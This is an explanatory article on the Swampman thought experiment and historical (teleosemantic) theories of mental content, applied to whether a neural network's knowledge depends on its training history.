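# Swampman and whether a model's knowledge depends on its training history

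## What is the Swampman case, and how does it carry over to a trained model?

Swampman is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about an exact physical copy of a person that comes into being by accident and so has no past. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced it under that name in his 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind", and philosophers have since used it to test theories of what makes a mental state be about something. On some of those theories, what a state means depends on how the creature came to have it, so a creature could match a thinking person atom for atom and have no thoughts. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because two networks can contain exactly the same numbers even if those numbers were produced in different ways.

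### Davidson's story and his verdict

Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and types what look like articles on the philosophy of language, and nobody notices a difference.

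Davidson still thought there was a difference. The replica does not recognise his friends, he argued, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". It does not know their names or remember the house. When it makes the sound "house", it does not mean what Davidson meant, because it never learned the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning. More generally, he could not see how the replica could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

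Hardly anyone disputes the claims about remembering and recognising, because by definition both require an earlier encounter, which the replica never had. The last claim, that the replica has no thoughts at all, is more controversial.

Davidson's reason was a view about how words and thoughts come to be about things. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a certain sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon", and the thought behind it is probably that the moon is there. People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson held that all language and thought must ultimately depend on some direct connections of this kind, and the replica has none. He added that the argument needs no science fiction, since it depends on how anyone could learn a language or work out what a speaker means. In a footnote, he allowed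 that an accidental creature could think, given enough time interacting with the world.

Davidson used sunburn to show that what counts as a particular bodily state can depend on the past. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition while only one of them is sunburned, because only one got that way from the sun. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, and a belief can likewise be a state of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the similar example of a mosquito bite, which a surgeon could copy perfectly without the copy being a mosquito bite. It contrasts this with cancer, which radiation can cause but which someone has or lacks solely because of the body's present condition. The sunburn comparison therefore shows that Davidson's position is coherent, but not whether thoughts actually depend on history in the way sunburn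 does.

Many philosophers thought it was like cancer. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, shows the appeal of that view with an example: if someone asks the replica whether it should change careers, it will consider the job market and give a thoughtful reply. Jerry Fodor, quoted at length in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, held that Swampman means water by "water" because water is what would cause him to use the word, even if no water has yet done so.

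### Earlier versions

Davidson claimed no originality for the story and credited Stephen Stich with a very similar one. In 1976, Christopher Boorse had imagined a species of lions suddenly coming into existence without evolution or design. He was arguing against the theory that a biological part's function is whatever effect explains why the part is there. Boorse thought an instant lion's heart would plainly still have a function. But as Garson points out in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, these hearts have no function on Boorse's own later account either, because it measures a part's typical effect over a long stretch of the species' past, perhaps millennia.

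In 1984, Ruth Millikan described a version in which molecules in random motion happen to form your exact double. She wrote that the double would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. Her *On Swampkinds* later compared this passage with Davidson's. Davidson was troubled that the replica had no personal past of learning and dealing with things. Millikan was more troubled that it had no ancestors, and so lacked the evolutionary history that equips humans with organs for thinking. Davidson's replica can acquire a personal past by living for a while among houses and friends, but it can never acquire ancestors.

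### Content and misrepresentation

Swampman may lack what philosophers call content. The content of a state is what it is about, and what makes it true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why this is puzzling. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false if he did not. Yet the thought is an arrangement of neurons, just as the spoken sentence is a pattern of sound waves, and it is hard to see how either could have any bearing on where he travelled. We can begin to explain the sentence's content by saying that speakers take it to be about Presley, but taking it that way is itself having a thought. If thoughts in turn got their content from further thoughts, the explanation would never end. Something other than interpretation by a mind must therefore give some states their content, and rival theories try to identify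 it.

Any such theory has to allow for error. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to distinguish three parts of a mistake: the state in your head, the thing you apply it to (the paper), and the state's content (cat). A state misrepresents when the world does not match its content. If the state had no settled content, there would be nothing for the paper to fail to match, and you could not have been wrong.

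This shows how severe the verdict on Swampman is. If the same paper blew past him, his brain would go into the state that Davidson's would have gone into, and he would turn his head to look for the cat. But if his states have no content, he has made no mistake, and he would not have been right if it had been a cat. Millikan accepts this. On her view, Swampman does not think, so he cannot think truly or falsely.

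It is easy to confuse three questions here: whether a state has any content at all or is merely a physical condition that causes behaviour, which content it has (cat, say, or small furry animal), and whether a state with a true content amounts to knowledge. Knowledge depends on the outside world in a way that belief may not, since nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. Even a true belief can fall short of knowledge, as when someone correctly guesses that it is raining. One could therefore hold that Swampman has beliefs from his first moment, many of them true, and still deny that he knows anything, because his beliefs fit the world only by extraordinary luck.

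### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers, which its people also call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. He considered a speaker on Earth in 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, and a double on Twin Earth who was identical in every inner respect. Putnam argued that the speaker on Earth still meant H2O by "water", while the double meant XYZ.

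Both of Putnam's speakers mean something, and his case concerns only what they mean. Swampman has no past at all, so his case raises the further question of whether he means anything. Someone can agree with Putnam without agreeing with Davidson. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* distinguishes having no history from having a history with nothing. A visitor from Twin Earth who calls our water "water" makes a mistake, because years of use tie his word to XYZ. Swampman has no earlier use for his present habits to conflict with, so perhaps those habits can settle what he means.

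Swampman also separates the role of a creature's past from that of its surroundings, which Twin Earth does not. Putnam's speakers differ in both, so the example cannot show which difference changes what they mean. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* takes up an analysis by Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who distinguish the view that content depends on past dealings with the world from the view that it depends only on present surroundings and on how a creature is disposed to respond to them. Swampman lives in Davidson's house among Davidson's friends, so if he has no thoughts, the reason must be his missing past.

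### From people to weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sums before passing them on. The weights and the architecture (the plan of layers and connections) together determine how the network responds to any input.

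A training run is the complete process of adjusting a model's weights, usually starting from random values. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus a small constant times the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The program repeats this with further batches and may continue for millions of steps. The starting values, the data, the order of the data and the update rule make up the history of the run. The result is a file of numbers that need not contain any record of that history.

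Duplicating a person exactly, as in the Swampman story, would take a lightning strike and an incredible coincidence, but a trained network can be duplicated with a copy command. Two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same outputs from the same inputs, apart from small rounding differences between machines and any random draws in choosing an output. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* objects to the original story that a being that came into existence in an instant, and in a different spot from the man it replaced, could not simply carry on as he did and might well be insane. Whether or not this objection works for people, it does not apply to a copied network, because a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it and can start equally well on any suitable machine.

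In a network that sorts photographs, one number in the middle layers might go high when the picture shows a cat. Suppose it also goes high for a photograph of crumpled paper. If the network was trained in the ordinary way, we can naturally explain why this is an error by saying that training shaped the weights that produce the number because the number helped to pick out cats. A duplicate with the same weights, but no training, would produce the same high number for the same photograph. Whether that is also an error is Davidson's question about Swampman, applied to a model.

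A duplicate model with a different past could arise in three ways. The first is another training run, on other data or on the same data in a different order, that happens to end at the same weights. Both models then have a history of learning, and the question is whether differences between those histories affect what the models' states mean or what the models know.

The second route starts from an existing model. Copying its file carries over every weight. Distillation trains a new model (the student) to match the outputs of an older one (the teacher). The student normally ends up with different weights, so it behaves much like the teacher but is not strictly a duplicate. Neither is a true Swampman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson, since a copy resembles the original because it was made from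 it, while Swampman's resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence.

The remaining case is chance, in which a random number generator produces weights that happen to be good ones. This case fully matches Swampman, including its improbability. A model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and nobody will ever draw a particular one at random. The chance is far higher for a network with a few dozen weights stored at low enough precision.

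These cases matter to anyone who wants a model to report what it knows. A model may use information in its predictions that it never states in its answers, and researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge hope to train an added component to answer questions from the model's internal state. To check those answers, an auditor has to determine what the internal state is about and whether the model knows what is in it. If that depends only on the model's present structure and surroundings, an auditor who has the model's file and can watch it in use has all the evidence needed. If it also depends on history, that evidence may not be enough, just as the doctor in Davidson's example may examine burned skin as closely as medicine allows and still not learn whether the sun caused the burn.

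## Why do some theories make content depend on history?

The simplest causal theory of content leaves no room for error. It holds that a state is about whatever causes it:

*State S means p if and only if p causes S.*

Suppose again that blowing crumpled paper puts you into the state that cats usually put you into. Because the paper is now one of the state's causes, this theory implies that the state is about crumpled paper as well as cats, and that you have made no mistake. Any further mistake would likewise add to what the state is about. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the state ends up meaning "cat or crumpled paper" when it should mean only "cat".

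The theory also has trouble with thoughts that involve no mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. Talk about a dog caused Scott's thought of a cat, so the theory makes talk about dogs part of what the thought is about. Another problem is that causes form chains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of someone seeing a dog: light travels from the dog to the eye and forms an image on the retina, which leads to brain activity. The dog, the light and the image all help to cause the brain state, and causation alone does not pick out the dog as its content.

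A theory that counts only the causes operating in good conditions, such as daylight and close range, needs to define those conditions without relying on the state's content. If good conditions are just those in which only cats cause the state, the explanation is circular. A state's content also need not be its most common cause. Papineau discusses vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls, because missing an eagle can be fatal and looking up needlessly does little harm. Even then, the call would mean that there is an eagle.

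### The frog and the pellet

Frogs catch flies by snapping their tongues at them. Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and trigger the snap. If an experimenter flicks a small black pellet past the frog, the same cells fire in the same way and the frog snaps at the pellet. On the causal theory, the firing means "fly or pellet", so the frog was right. The frog's current dispositions don't show that it made a mistake either, since a healthy frog is disposed to snap at both.

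The frog's past distinguishes flies from pellets. Its ancestors ate flies, not pellets, and the arrangement of cells and tongue spread because it caught flies. If the arrangement's function is to catch flies, it fails when the frog catches a pellet, and we can call the firing that led to the snap an error.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content by the functions of states and of the mechanisms that make or use them. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the explanation of error among their advantages, but says they are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

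### Why functions need a past

Saying that the frog makes an error assumes that something can have a function and fail to perform it. This is impossible under one common notion of function, which comes from Robert Cummins. A Cummins function is something a part actually does that contributes to what the larger system can do (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford 2013, in *Millikan and Her Critics*). A gland that can no longer secrete its hormone does not have the Cummins function of secreting it, so it is not failing to perform that function.

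But damage to a gland today cannot change what earlier glands did. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that uses this kind of fact. The function of X is Z, he wrote, if and only if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts pump blood, for example, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. But the definition covers too much, as Wright later conceded. Suppose a man grips a pole, the grip lets an electric current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. The grip is still there because it lets the current through, so by Wright's definition the grip's function is to let the current through.

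Most later versions therefore require selection, a process that keeps or spreads some things rather than others because of what they do. The process also can't depend on anyone's intentions, because a theory that explained the frog's content by a designer's plans would still have to explain the content of those plans.

Another question is how far back to look. Natural selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors for flying, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Some theorists conclude that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Even when every member of a species has a trait, selection may be maintaining it by weeding out harmful mutations.

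Papineau accepts a historical theory but denies that the disjunction problem is a reason to accept one. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he points out that ordinary people assign the right truth conditions to each other's beliefs without using any biology. One could reply that people can recognise a belief without knowing what gives it its content. Still, the frog example shows only that a history of selection could make the frog's response to the pellet an error, and leaves open whether something else could too. Papineau himself claims that selection turns out to lie behind the states we call beliefs, much as the liquid we call water turned out to be H2O.

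### Millikan: copies, producers and consumers

Millikan's theory rests on what she calls proper functions, which a thing can get in two ways. The first is by copying. An item has the proper function of doing F if it was copied, directly or through intermediate copies, from earlier items that did F partly because of the features the copying preserved, and if it exists partly because those earlier items did F.

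Your heart is a copy of your ancestors' hearts in this sense, through the genes that built it. It inherits the function of pumping from them and would keep that function even if it were too damaged to pump. Hearts also thump, but thumping is a side effect rather than a function because it did not help hearts to spread. A lump of tissue that happened to match a heart perfectly would inherit no function, because it would not be a copy.

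The second way allows new things to have functions. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to match the skin to its background. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. Papineau applies the idea to thoughts. He doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before he wrote it down, but the thought could get a function from the system that builds complex thoughts out of simpler concepts.

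Millikan gets from functions to content by distinguishing the producer of a representation from its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers that hear the slap take cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers, although a producer and consumer can also be mechanisms inside one animal. Taking cover has the function of getting the consumers away from danger, and it succeeded in the past when there was danger at the time and place of the slap.

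Millikan uses "Normal explanation" for the shortest general account of how something succeeded in the past, and "Normal conditions" for the conditions that account mentions. She capitalises "Normal" because it doesn't mean "usual". Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but the Normal explanation of how sperm perform their function is still about the ones that do. Similarly, a beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms.

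The beavers also needed oxygen to escape, yet the slap does not mean that there is oxygen. Millikan's explanation is that representations correspond to the world by a mapping rule, under which changes in the representation match changes in what it represents. The time and place of a slap vary with the time and place of danger, and have nothing to do with oxygen. A honeybee's dance follows a more elaborate rule, in which the angle and length of the dance match the direction and distance of nectar. A dance at an angle that no bee has ever used before still has a meaning, because the rule covers it. Put together, this gives Millikan's condition:

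*State S means p if and only if p is what S has to correspond to, under its mapping rule, for S's consumers to perform their proper functions in the way that explains their past success.*

The evolutionary past matters most here. In her paper on Swampman, Millikan argues that a thought's reference also depends on the individual's own dealings with the world, but that evolution determines how those dealings fix the reference. She sets no minimum number of past successes, but she requires earlier items to have performed the function often enough to help explain why the present one exists.

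At his first moment, Swampman has no proper functions, because he matches Davidson without being a copy of him or of anyone else. A day of learning would not normally give him any. A child's new concepts can get derived functions from the child's learning mechanisms, but Swampman's learning mechanisms have no functions to pass on. However, Millikan also held that learning by trial and error can be a kind of selection and create functions directly. If Swampman tried several ways of opening a door and kept the one that worked, that habit seems to have a function by the evening under her definition, even though she held that he does not think.

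### Papineau: what the behaviour is for

Papineau's version also begins with the consumer. Suppose a consumer responds to state S with behaviour B, and the biological purpose of the consumer is to achieve some end E. Then:

*State S means p if and only if p is the condition that ensures that B will achieve E.*

For the frog, S is the firing of the cells, B is the snap and E is catching a fly, so p is the presence of a fly in that direction. But Papineau raises a difficulty for his own account. Catching a fly helped a frog's ancestors only if the fly reached the stomach and its nutrients reached the blood, so it is unclear why the firing should mean "fly" rather than "stomach filler", "nutrient source" or even "something that will help me reproduce".

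Papineau answers with Karen Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a function specific to it. A heart's specific function is to pump. Pumping helps to move oxygen around the body, but if no oxygen arrives because the lungs have failed, nothing is wrong with the heart. The system that aims the frog's tongue has similarly performed its function once it has caught a fly, even if the frog then cannot swallow. Because the firing guides that system, the firing means that there is a fly. Papineau had earlier concluded that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate, and he credits Neander's idea with changing his mind.

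In animals with desires, E can be whatever the desire is for. This allows Papineau to deal with false beliefs that happen to turn out well. Suppose a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, falsely believing it has water, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water by luck, but the belief has not performed its function of matching the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Papineau's theory includes other kinds of history besides genetic evolution, because no genes spread as a result of making people want a new iPhone. One is learning, in which an individual keeps some responses and drops others. When learning keeps a response because of some effect, producing that effect becomes the response's function. The theory also includes the history of traits that children pick up from their parents by imitation or other non-genetic means.

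Swampman has none of these pasts at his first moment, so on this theory nothing in him has content. After a day of learning, the responses he had kept because they worked would have functions, and the states that guided them could have content. The rest of what he seemed to know, such as the habits of speech he shared with Davidson from the start, would not have content until he kept it because it had worked for him. Papineau does not say how many successes would be enough.

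### Neander: what the senses respond to

The theories of Millikan and Papineau have some odd consequences. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them. They climb hills to get nearer to the red sunrise, the snorf cannot follow, and the mutation spreads. On Papineau's condition, the state that red things cause in these kimu means something like "no snorf here" rather than the more obvious "red", because approaching red things helped the kimu only by taking them away from the snorf. Papineau accepts this for a creature that does nothing else with the state. If the kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, he argues, it might well mean "red".

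Neander's informational version of teleosemantics avoids the result by looking at the producer instead. Sensory systems, she argues, have response functions, which are functions to respond to one thing by doing another:

*Sensory state S means p if and only if the system that produces S has the function of producing it in response to p.*

On this account the kimu's state means "red", and the frog's firing means that something small, dark and moving is there. Firing at a pellet is then no longer an error, because the pellet fits that description and the frog's eyes have responded as they should. A frog misrepresents only if its cells fire at something that isn't small, dark and moving, as a damaged frog's might. The historical theories agree that selection determines which of the frog's states are errors, but disagree about whether its response to the pellet is one.

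Papineau thinks Neander reached this view by wrongly assuming that a healthy animal's parts cannot fail just because the surroundings are unhelpful. Millikan objects by pointing to true beliefs formed in the wrong way. Suppose someone concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief carries no information about him, since it would have arisen whether or not he was there. Yet, as Ryder and colleagues report her argument, the belief is true and serves its consumer as well as any other. She concludes that the producer's function is to make true representations, however it makes them. This is a strong argument about beliefs, but Neander's claim is about the senses, where selection more plausibly favoured a particular way of responding to the world.

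For Neander, the history that matters is the species' history. In her 1991 definition, the function of a part is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes. No part of Swampman's eyes has a function under this definition, either at his first moment or after a day of learning, because he has no ancestors. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that learned concepts may need another kind of function, and describes a proposal by Garson to loosen the notion of selection. Under this proposal, a process counts as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if it copies nothing. The brain might do this with its own connections, in which case Swampman's brain could begin to acquire functions during the day.

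### Dretske: a period of learning

Fred Dretske made the individual's own learning central. He began with a strict notion of indication, in which S indicates p if, given certain background conditions, the probability of p when S occurs is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels begin to press the buttons, the ringing no longer indicates that someone is there. A state therefore cannot indicate something falsely, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it, just as a gland can fail to perform its function.

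Learning can supply the function. Suppose an animal sees a light whenever there is a peanut on its right. The light causes some state S in its brain. At first S has no particular effect on its behaviour, but when the animal happens to reach to the right it gets a peanut, and over several trials S comes to trigger the reach. The animal's brain now has this wiring because S indicated a peanut. Dretske described this as recruitment, and in outline his condition is:

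*State S means p if and only if a learning process gave S control over some movement because S indicated p.*

After the learning period, an experimenter can switch on the light without providing a peanut. The animal goes into state S and reaches for a peanut that isn't there. S misrepresents because it still has the function it acquired during learning.

Requiring strict indication is a problem because it makes error impossible during the learning period. If the light had come on even once without a peanut, S would not strictly have indicated peanuts, and learning could not have recruited it to indicate them. Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this standard. Dretske sometimes wrote as if a looser notion of indication would be enough, but he never developed one and had earlier argued against it.

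Dretske was more worried about how to determine what something's function is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and in their waters magnetic north also points down, towards oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This is a natural case of misrepresentation only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, because if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

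In 1986 Dretske suggested that this problem goes away for a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. Its state could not then mean any fixed list of signs, so it must be about the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that every creature stops learning when it dies, and the list is then complete. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, but he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

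Swampman could acquire that kind of content without having ancestors, but he has none at his first moment because lightning, rather than learning, wired his brain. After a day he would have some, in whichever states had come to control his movements through learning because of what they indicated. Dretske's condition doesn't specify a number of trials, so a few might be enough if the link between a state and a movement had formed because of what the state indicated. But each state has to acquire its content separately, so Swampman could spend the day learning where the light switches are and still have no learned state about the moon.

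### Shea: several kinds of past

Nicholas Shea's theory, which is based on what he calls task functions, allows several kinds of history to help determine content. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances, as a squirrel does when it keeps reaching a bird feeder despite wind and falls. Second, either someone must have designed the system to produce the outcome, or an earlier process must have stabilised it. Shea recognises three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of the individual organism. For example, a bacterium that turns away from a harmful chemical is more likely to survive and do so again.

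To show how content enters, Shea describes a small machine that moves along a line. One internal quantity, *r*, tracks its position. Another, *t*, sets a target. The machine calculates the difference, *d* = *t* − *r*, and uses it to drive its wheels, so that it stops when *d* reaches zero. At first *t* changes at random. But when the machine happens to stop at a charging point and recharges, *t* becomes fixed, and from then on it returns to that point wherever it starts. It succeeds because *r* matches its position and *t* matches the location of the charging point. If *r* is wrong because of interference, the machine stops in the wrong place, and we can explain the failure by saying that *r* misrepresented where it was. For cases like this, Shea's condition is:

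*State S means p if S carries information about p, and this information directly explains how the system performs its task functions.*

Carrying information is a weaker relation than Dretske's indication. It requires only that S makes p reliably more or less likely, for a non-accidental reason. The explanation has to be direct to deal with cases like the frog. The link between the firing and small dark things explains how frogs feed themselves only if we add that small dark things are usually food. The link between the firing and flying food explains this without that addition, so the firing means food, and firing at a pellet is again an error. Shea says "if" rather than "if and only if" because he thinks states can also get content in other ways, for example by having the same structure as what they represent, as a map does.

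The past matters here because watching the machine work now may not show whether it is succeeding. Shea imagines that an earthquake in a workshop throws the same sort of machine together by chance. It moves reliably to one spot until a random jolt changes *t*, and then it moves just as reliably to another. Nothing about the machine so far settles whether it has gone wrong or begun to succeed at a new task. But if it had already recharged at the first spot, and was still running because of that, going to the second would be a failure.

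Shea also considers using the likely future instead of the past, so that an outcome would count as a success if it would help the system survive or learn. He rejects this because there would be far too many functions, since almost anything might help in some circumstances. He also argues that future benefits, unlike past ones, cannot explain why the system behaves as it does now.

The history needed can be as short as one episode if the organism learns from it, although a lucky accident with no systematic explanation does not count. Shea applies this to two imaginary monkeys created by lightning in a swamp. One reaches for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither monkey's reaching is correct or incorrect. Soon the first monkey's reaching has fed it and its brain has reinforced the habit, and from then on it can reach correctly or incorrectly.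 Landau and Keren see this as a way for AI models to have representations even though the models did not evolve.

Survival is the most doubtful of Shea's three processes. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, a 2026 thesis, argues that it cannot provide functions for representation. Shea acknowledges that an action that keeps an animal alive preserves all of the animal's habits equally, whereas learning strengthens the particular habit that led to success. A duplicate that learned during its first day would not need the survival clause, because learning alone would give it some task functions.

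Even so, Shea's theory does not contradict Davidson about Swampman's thoughts. Shea designed it for simpler states, such as those that guide a hand towards a cup, and expects beliefs and conscious thoughts to need a different theory. By the evening, Swampman would have states that represented, correctly or incorrectly, where the cup was. Shea leaves open whether Swampman would also believe that there was a cup on the table.

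## Does the duplicate refute those theories?

*Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a defence of teleosemantics, begins with an informal survey of its author's colleagues, and Swampman turned out to be the main reason why they had not adopted the theory. Their objection can be written as an argument:

1. A creature like Swampman could exist.
2. From his first moment, he would have states with content, such as beliefs.
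3. At that moment, he would have no selection history.
4. If a historical theory is true, no state could have content without a selection history.
5. So the historical theories are false.

The conclusion follows, so a defender has to deny at least one of the first four lines.

Nobody relies heavily on denying premise 1, although Millikan playfully challenges it. Biologists told her that large molecules such as haemoglobin cannot form simply by the right ingredients colliding. Physicists told her that physical processes can in principle run backwards, so a body that had rotted into a swamp could reassemble itself. But that Swampman would keep running backwards, with his cells getting younger and his meals returning to the plate.

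Millikan, Neander and Dretske all deny premise 2. Papineau has at different times denied premise 4 and premise 2. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, agrees that Swampman has no content at first but argues that he gets some almost immediately, which makes denying premise 2 much less shocking.

The main support for premise 2 is how naturally Swampman deals with the world. Lalor points out that this ease depends on where he appears. On a planet with chaotic light and no familiar objects, even people sure that Swampman thinks would struggle to say what he was thinking about.

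### Real kinds

Millikan first asks whether the dispute is just about words. William James described some campers arguing about whether a man who walked round a tree had also gone round a squirrel on its trunk. The squirrel had kept moving so that its belly always faced him. The man had gone round it in one sense and not in another, and there was nothing else to disagree about. Human thinking normally comes with ancestors, a personal past, a certain wiring of the brain and certain ways of responding to the world. Swampman has only some of these, so perhaps we can just decide whether to call what he does "thinking".

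Millikan answers that a science can cover only things that are alike for a reason. She calls a group a real kind if we can learn about some members by observing others, for a good reason rather than by luck. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog. This works because frogs, though not genetically identical, copy their genes from a common pool, and selection keeps removing harmful changes. Humans are a real kind for the same reason, and Millikan thinks beliefs and desires are too.

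Swampman is like us by accident. Millikan considers an argument that seems to connect him to us. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and his exact double, Swampman, probably does too. On this argument, Swampman probably has the reflex because humans do. Millikan accepts the logic, but says that nothing in the world connects the human species to Swampman in a way that would make him likely to be like us. We know about his reflex only because the story makes him match Davidson, who has one.

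She also denies that swamp people could form a kind of their own, because accidents that can produce a double of Davidson can also produce something that differs from him by one molecule, then by two, and so on up to the Eiffel Tower. Since none of Swampman's organs has a proper function, she thinks that thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for a cannibal.

Part of this reply weakens Millikan's case. She concedes that Davidson and Swampman briefly belong to the same real kind, because they have exactly the same inner structure. Someone could discover by examining Swampman, but not by examining you, that Davidson speaks French with an accent. A psychologist would therefore have good reason to expect Swampman to behave as Davidson does. Whether she should also expect him to have Davidson's beliefs depends on whether beliefs require a history, which is the point in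 dispute. The Eiffel Tower argument is also too strong. A series of tiny changes leads from a working engine to a heap of scrap, but the laws of thermodynamics still apply to any working engine, however it came together.

The reply may also exclude too many thinkers. If beliefs form a kind by common descent, as humans do, then intelligent creatures that evolved on another planet would apparently have no beliefs.

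### Neander's cow and Dretske's car

Karen Neander's version, in her 1996 paper "Swampman Meets Swampcow", relies on the fact that biologists define species by descent. By that definition, Swampman is not human, and an accidental double of a cow would not be a cow. Neander thought that philosophers should not overrule biologists on this. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks what depends on it. This is a fair question, because biologists have settled on a historical definition of species but not of belief. According to Lalor, Neander also held that Swampman could not learn but only "replica-learn", and so acquire replica-beliefs. But this follows only if real learning requires mechanisms with an evolutionary past, which someone who accepts premise 2 will deny.

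Dretske tried to change people's intuitions by imagining an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel that came together by accident. Suppose the needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't move when someone fills the tank. This would be a fault in Dretske's own car, but he argued that the duplicate's gauge is not broken, because no one made it to show the fuel level. No part of the duplicate is supposed to do anything. Dretske hoped that people who agreed about the gauge would also agree that nothing in Swampman is supposed to show how the world is.

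Lalor gives a similar example about the body. A man has a heart attack, and at that moment an exact double appears, clutching its chest. On the historical view, something is wrong with the man's heart but nothing is wrong with the double's.

The car example is convincing about the gauge, but the gauge is for drivers and the car doesn't use it, whereas Swampman uses his own states to find the door. And if the duplicate car's engine runs, its pistons help to turn the wheels, so they have functions in Cummins's sense even though nobody designed them. The heart example may even help the other side. Richmond cites the philosopher Louise Antony's remark that a cancer doctor would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. A heart specialist would presumably treat the double too, and could easily say what was wrong with it.

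### Water and H2O

A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. If they have no beliefs or desires, they have no plans or relationships that death would cut short. Papineau first replied that they might still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen answered that cows are presumably conscious too, and most people think it acceptable to eat them. Papineau agreed that eating Swamppeople would be wrong, so he looked for a way to defend teleosemantics without dismissing our concern for them.

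His solution was to distinguish a role from whatever fills it. The everyday idea of water describes a role, that of something colourless, odourless, tasteless and safe to drink. Chemists found that H2O fills it. Everyday psychology likewise describes the role of a belief, and teleosemantics is the claim that, in the actual world, the states that fill this role have selection histories. If you were dying of thirst in an alien desert, you would be glad to find a pool of XYZ, a different substance that fills the water role, but this would not be evidence against the chemists' finding. Similarly, we would care about Swampman because he had states that filled the role of beliefs, but this is not evidence against teleosemantics.

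Premise 4 is then false, because the theory is only about what fills the role in the actual world. Papineau allowed that Swampman might have beliefs, if we use "belief" for whatever fills the role in the imagined situation.

Papineau later took a harder line. *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022) argues that "belief" names a kind of state with a selection history, so Swampman would definitely not represent anything. Papineau was responding to Peter Schulte, who had objected to the comparison with water. Being H2O makes something water because it explains how water behaves, unlike the fact that water covers 71% of the earth. Selection history doesn't seem to explain how a brain state behaves now. The brain's present structure explains that, and Swampman has the same structure.

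Papineau replies that the nature of a kind has to explain why its members' features occur together, but need not explain how each member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths or beaks, and the ability to swoop. They share this combination because each evolved under pressure to catch insects in flight, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor. He thinks representation is a kind of this sort. Animals that represent things tend to have different states for different circumstances, to recognise the same thing from many angles, and to adjust their responses through conditioning. Sophisticated eyes have evolved separately dozens of times. Selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances explains why such features keep appearing together, so he takes this kind of selection to be the essence of representation. His account also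 allows for thinkers from other planets, which Millikan's apparently does not.

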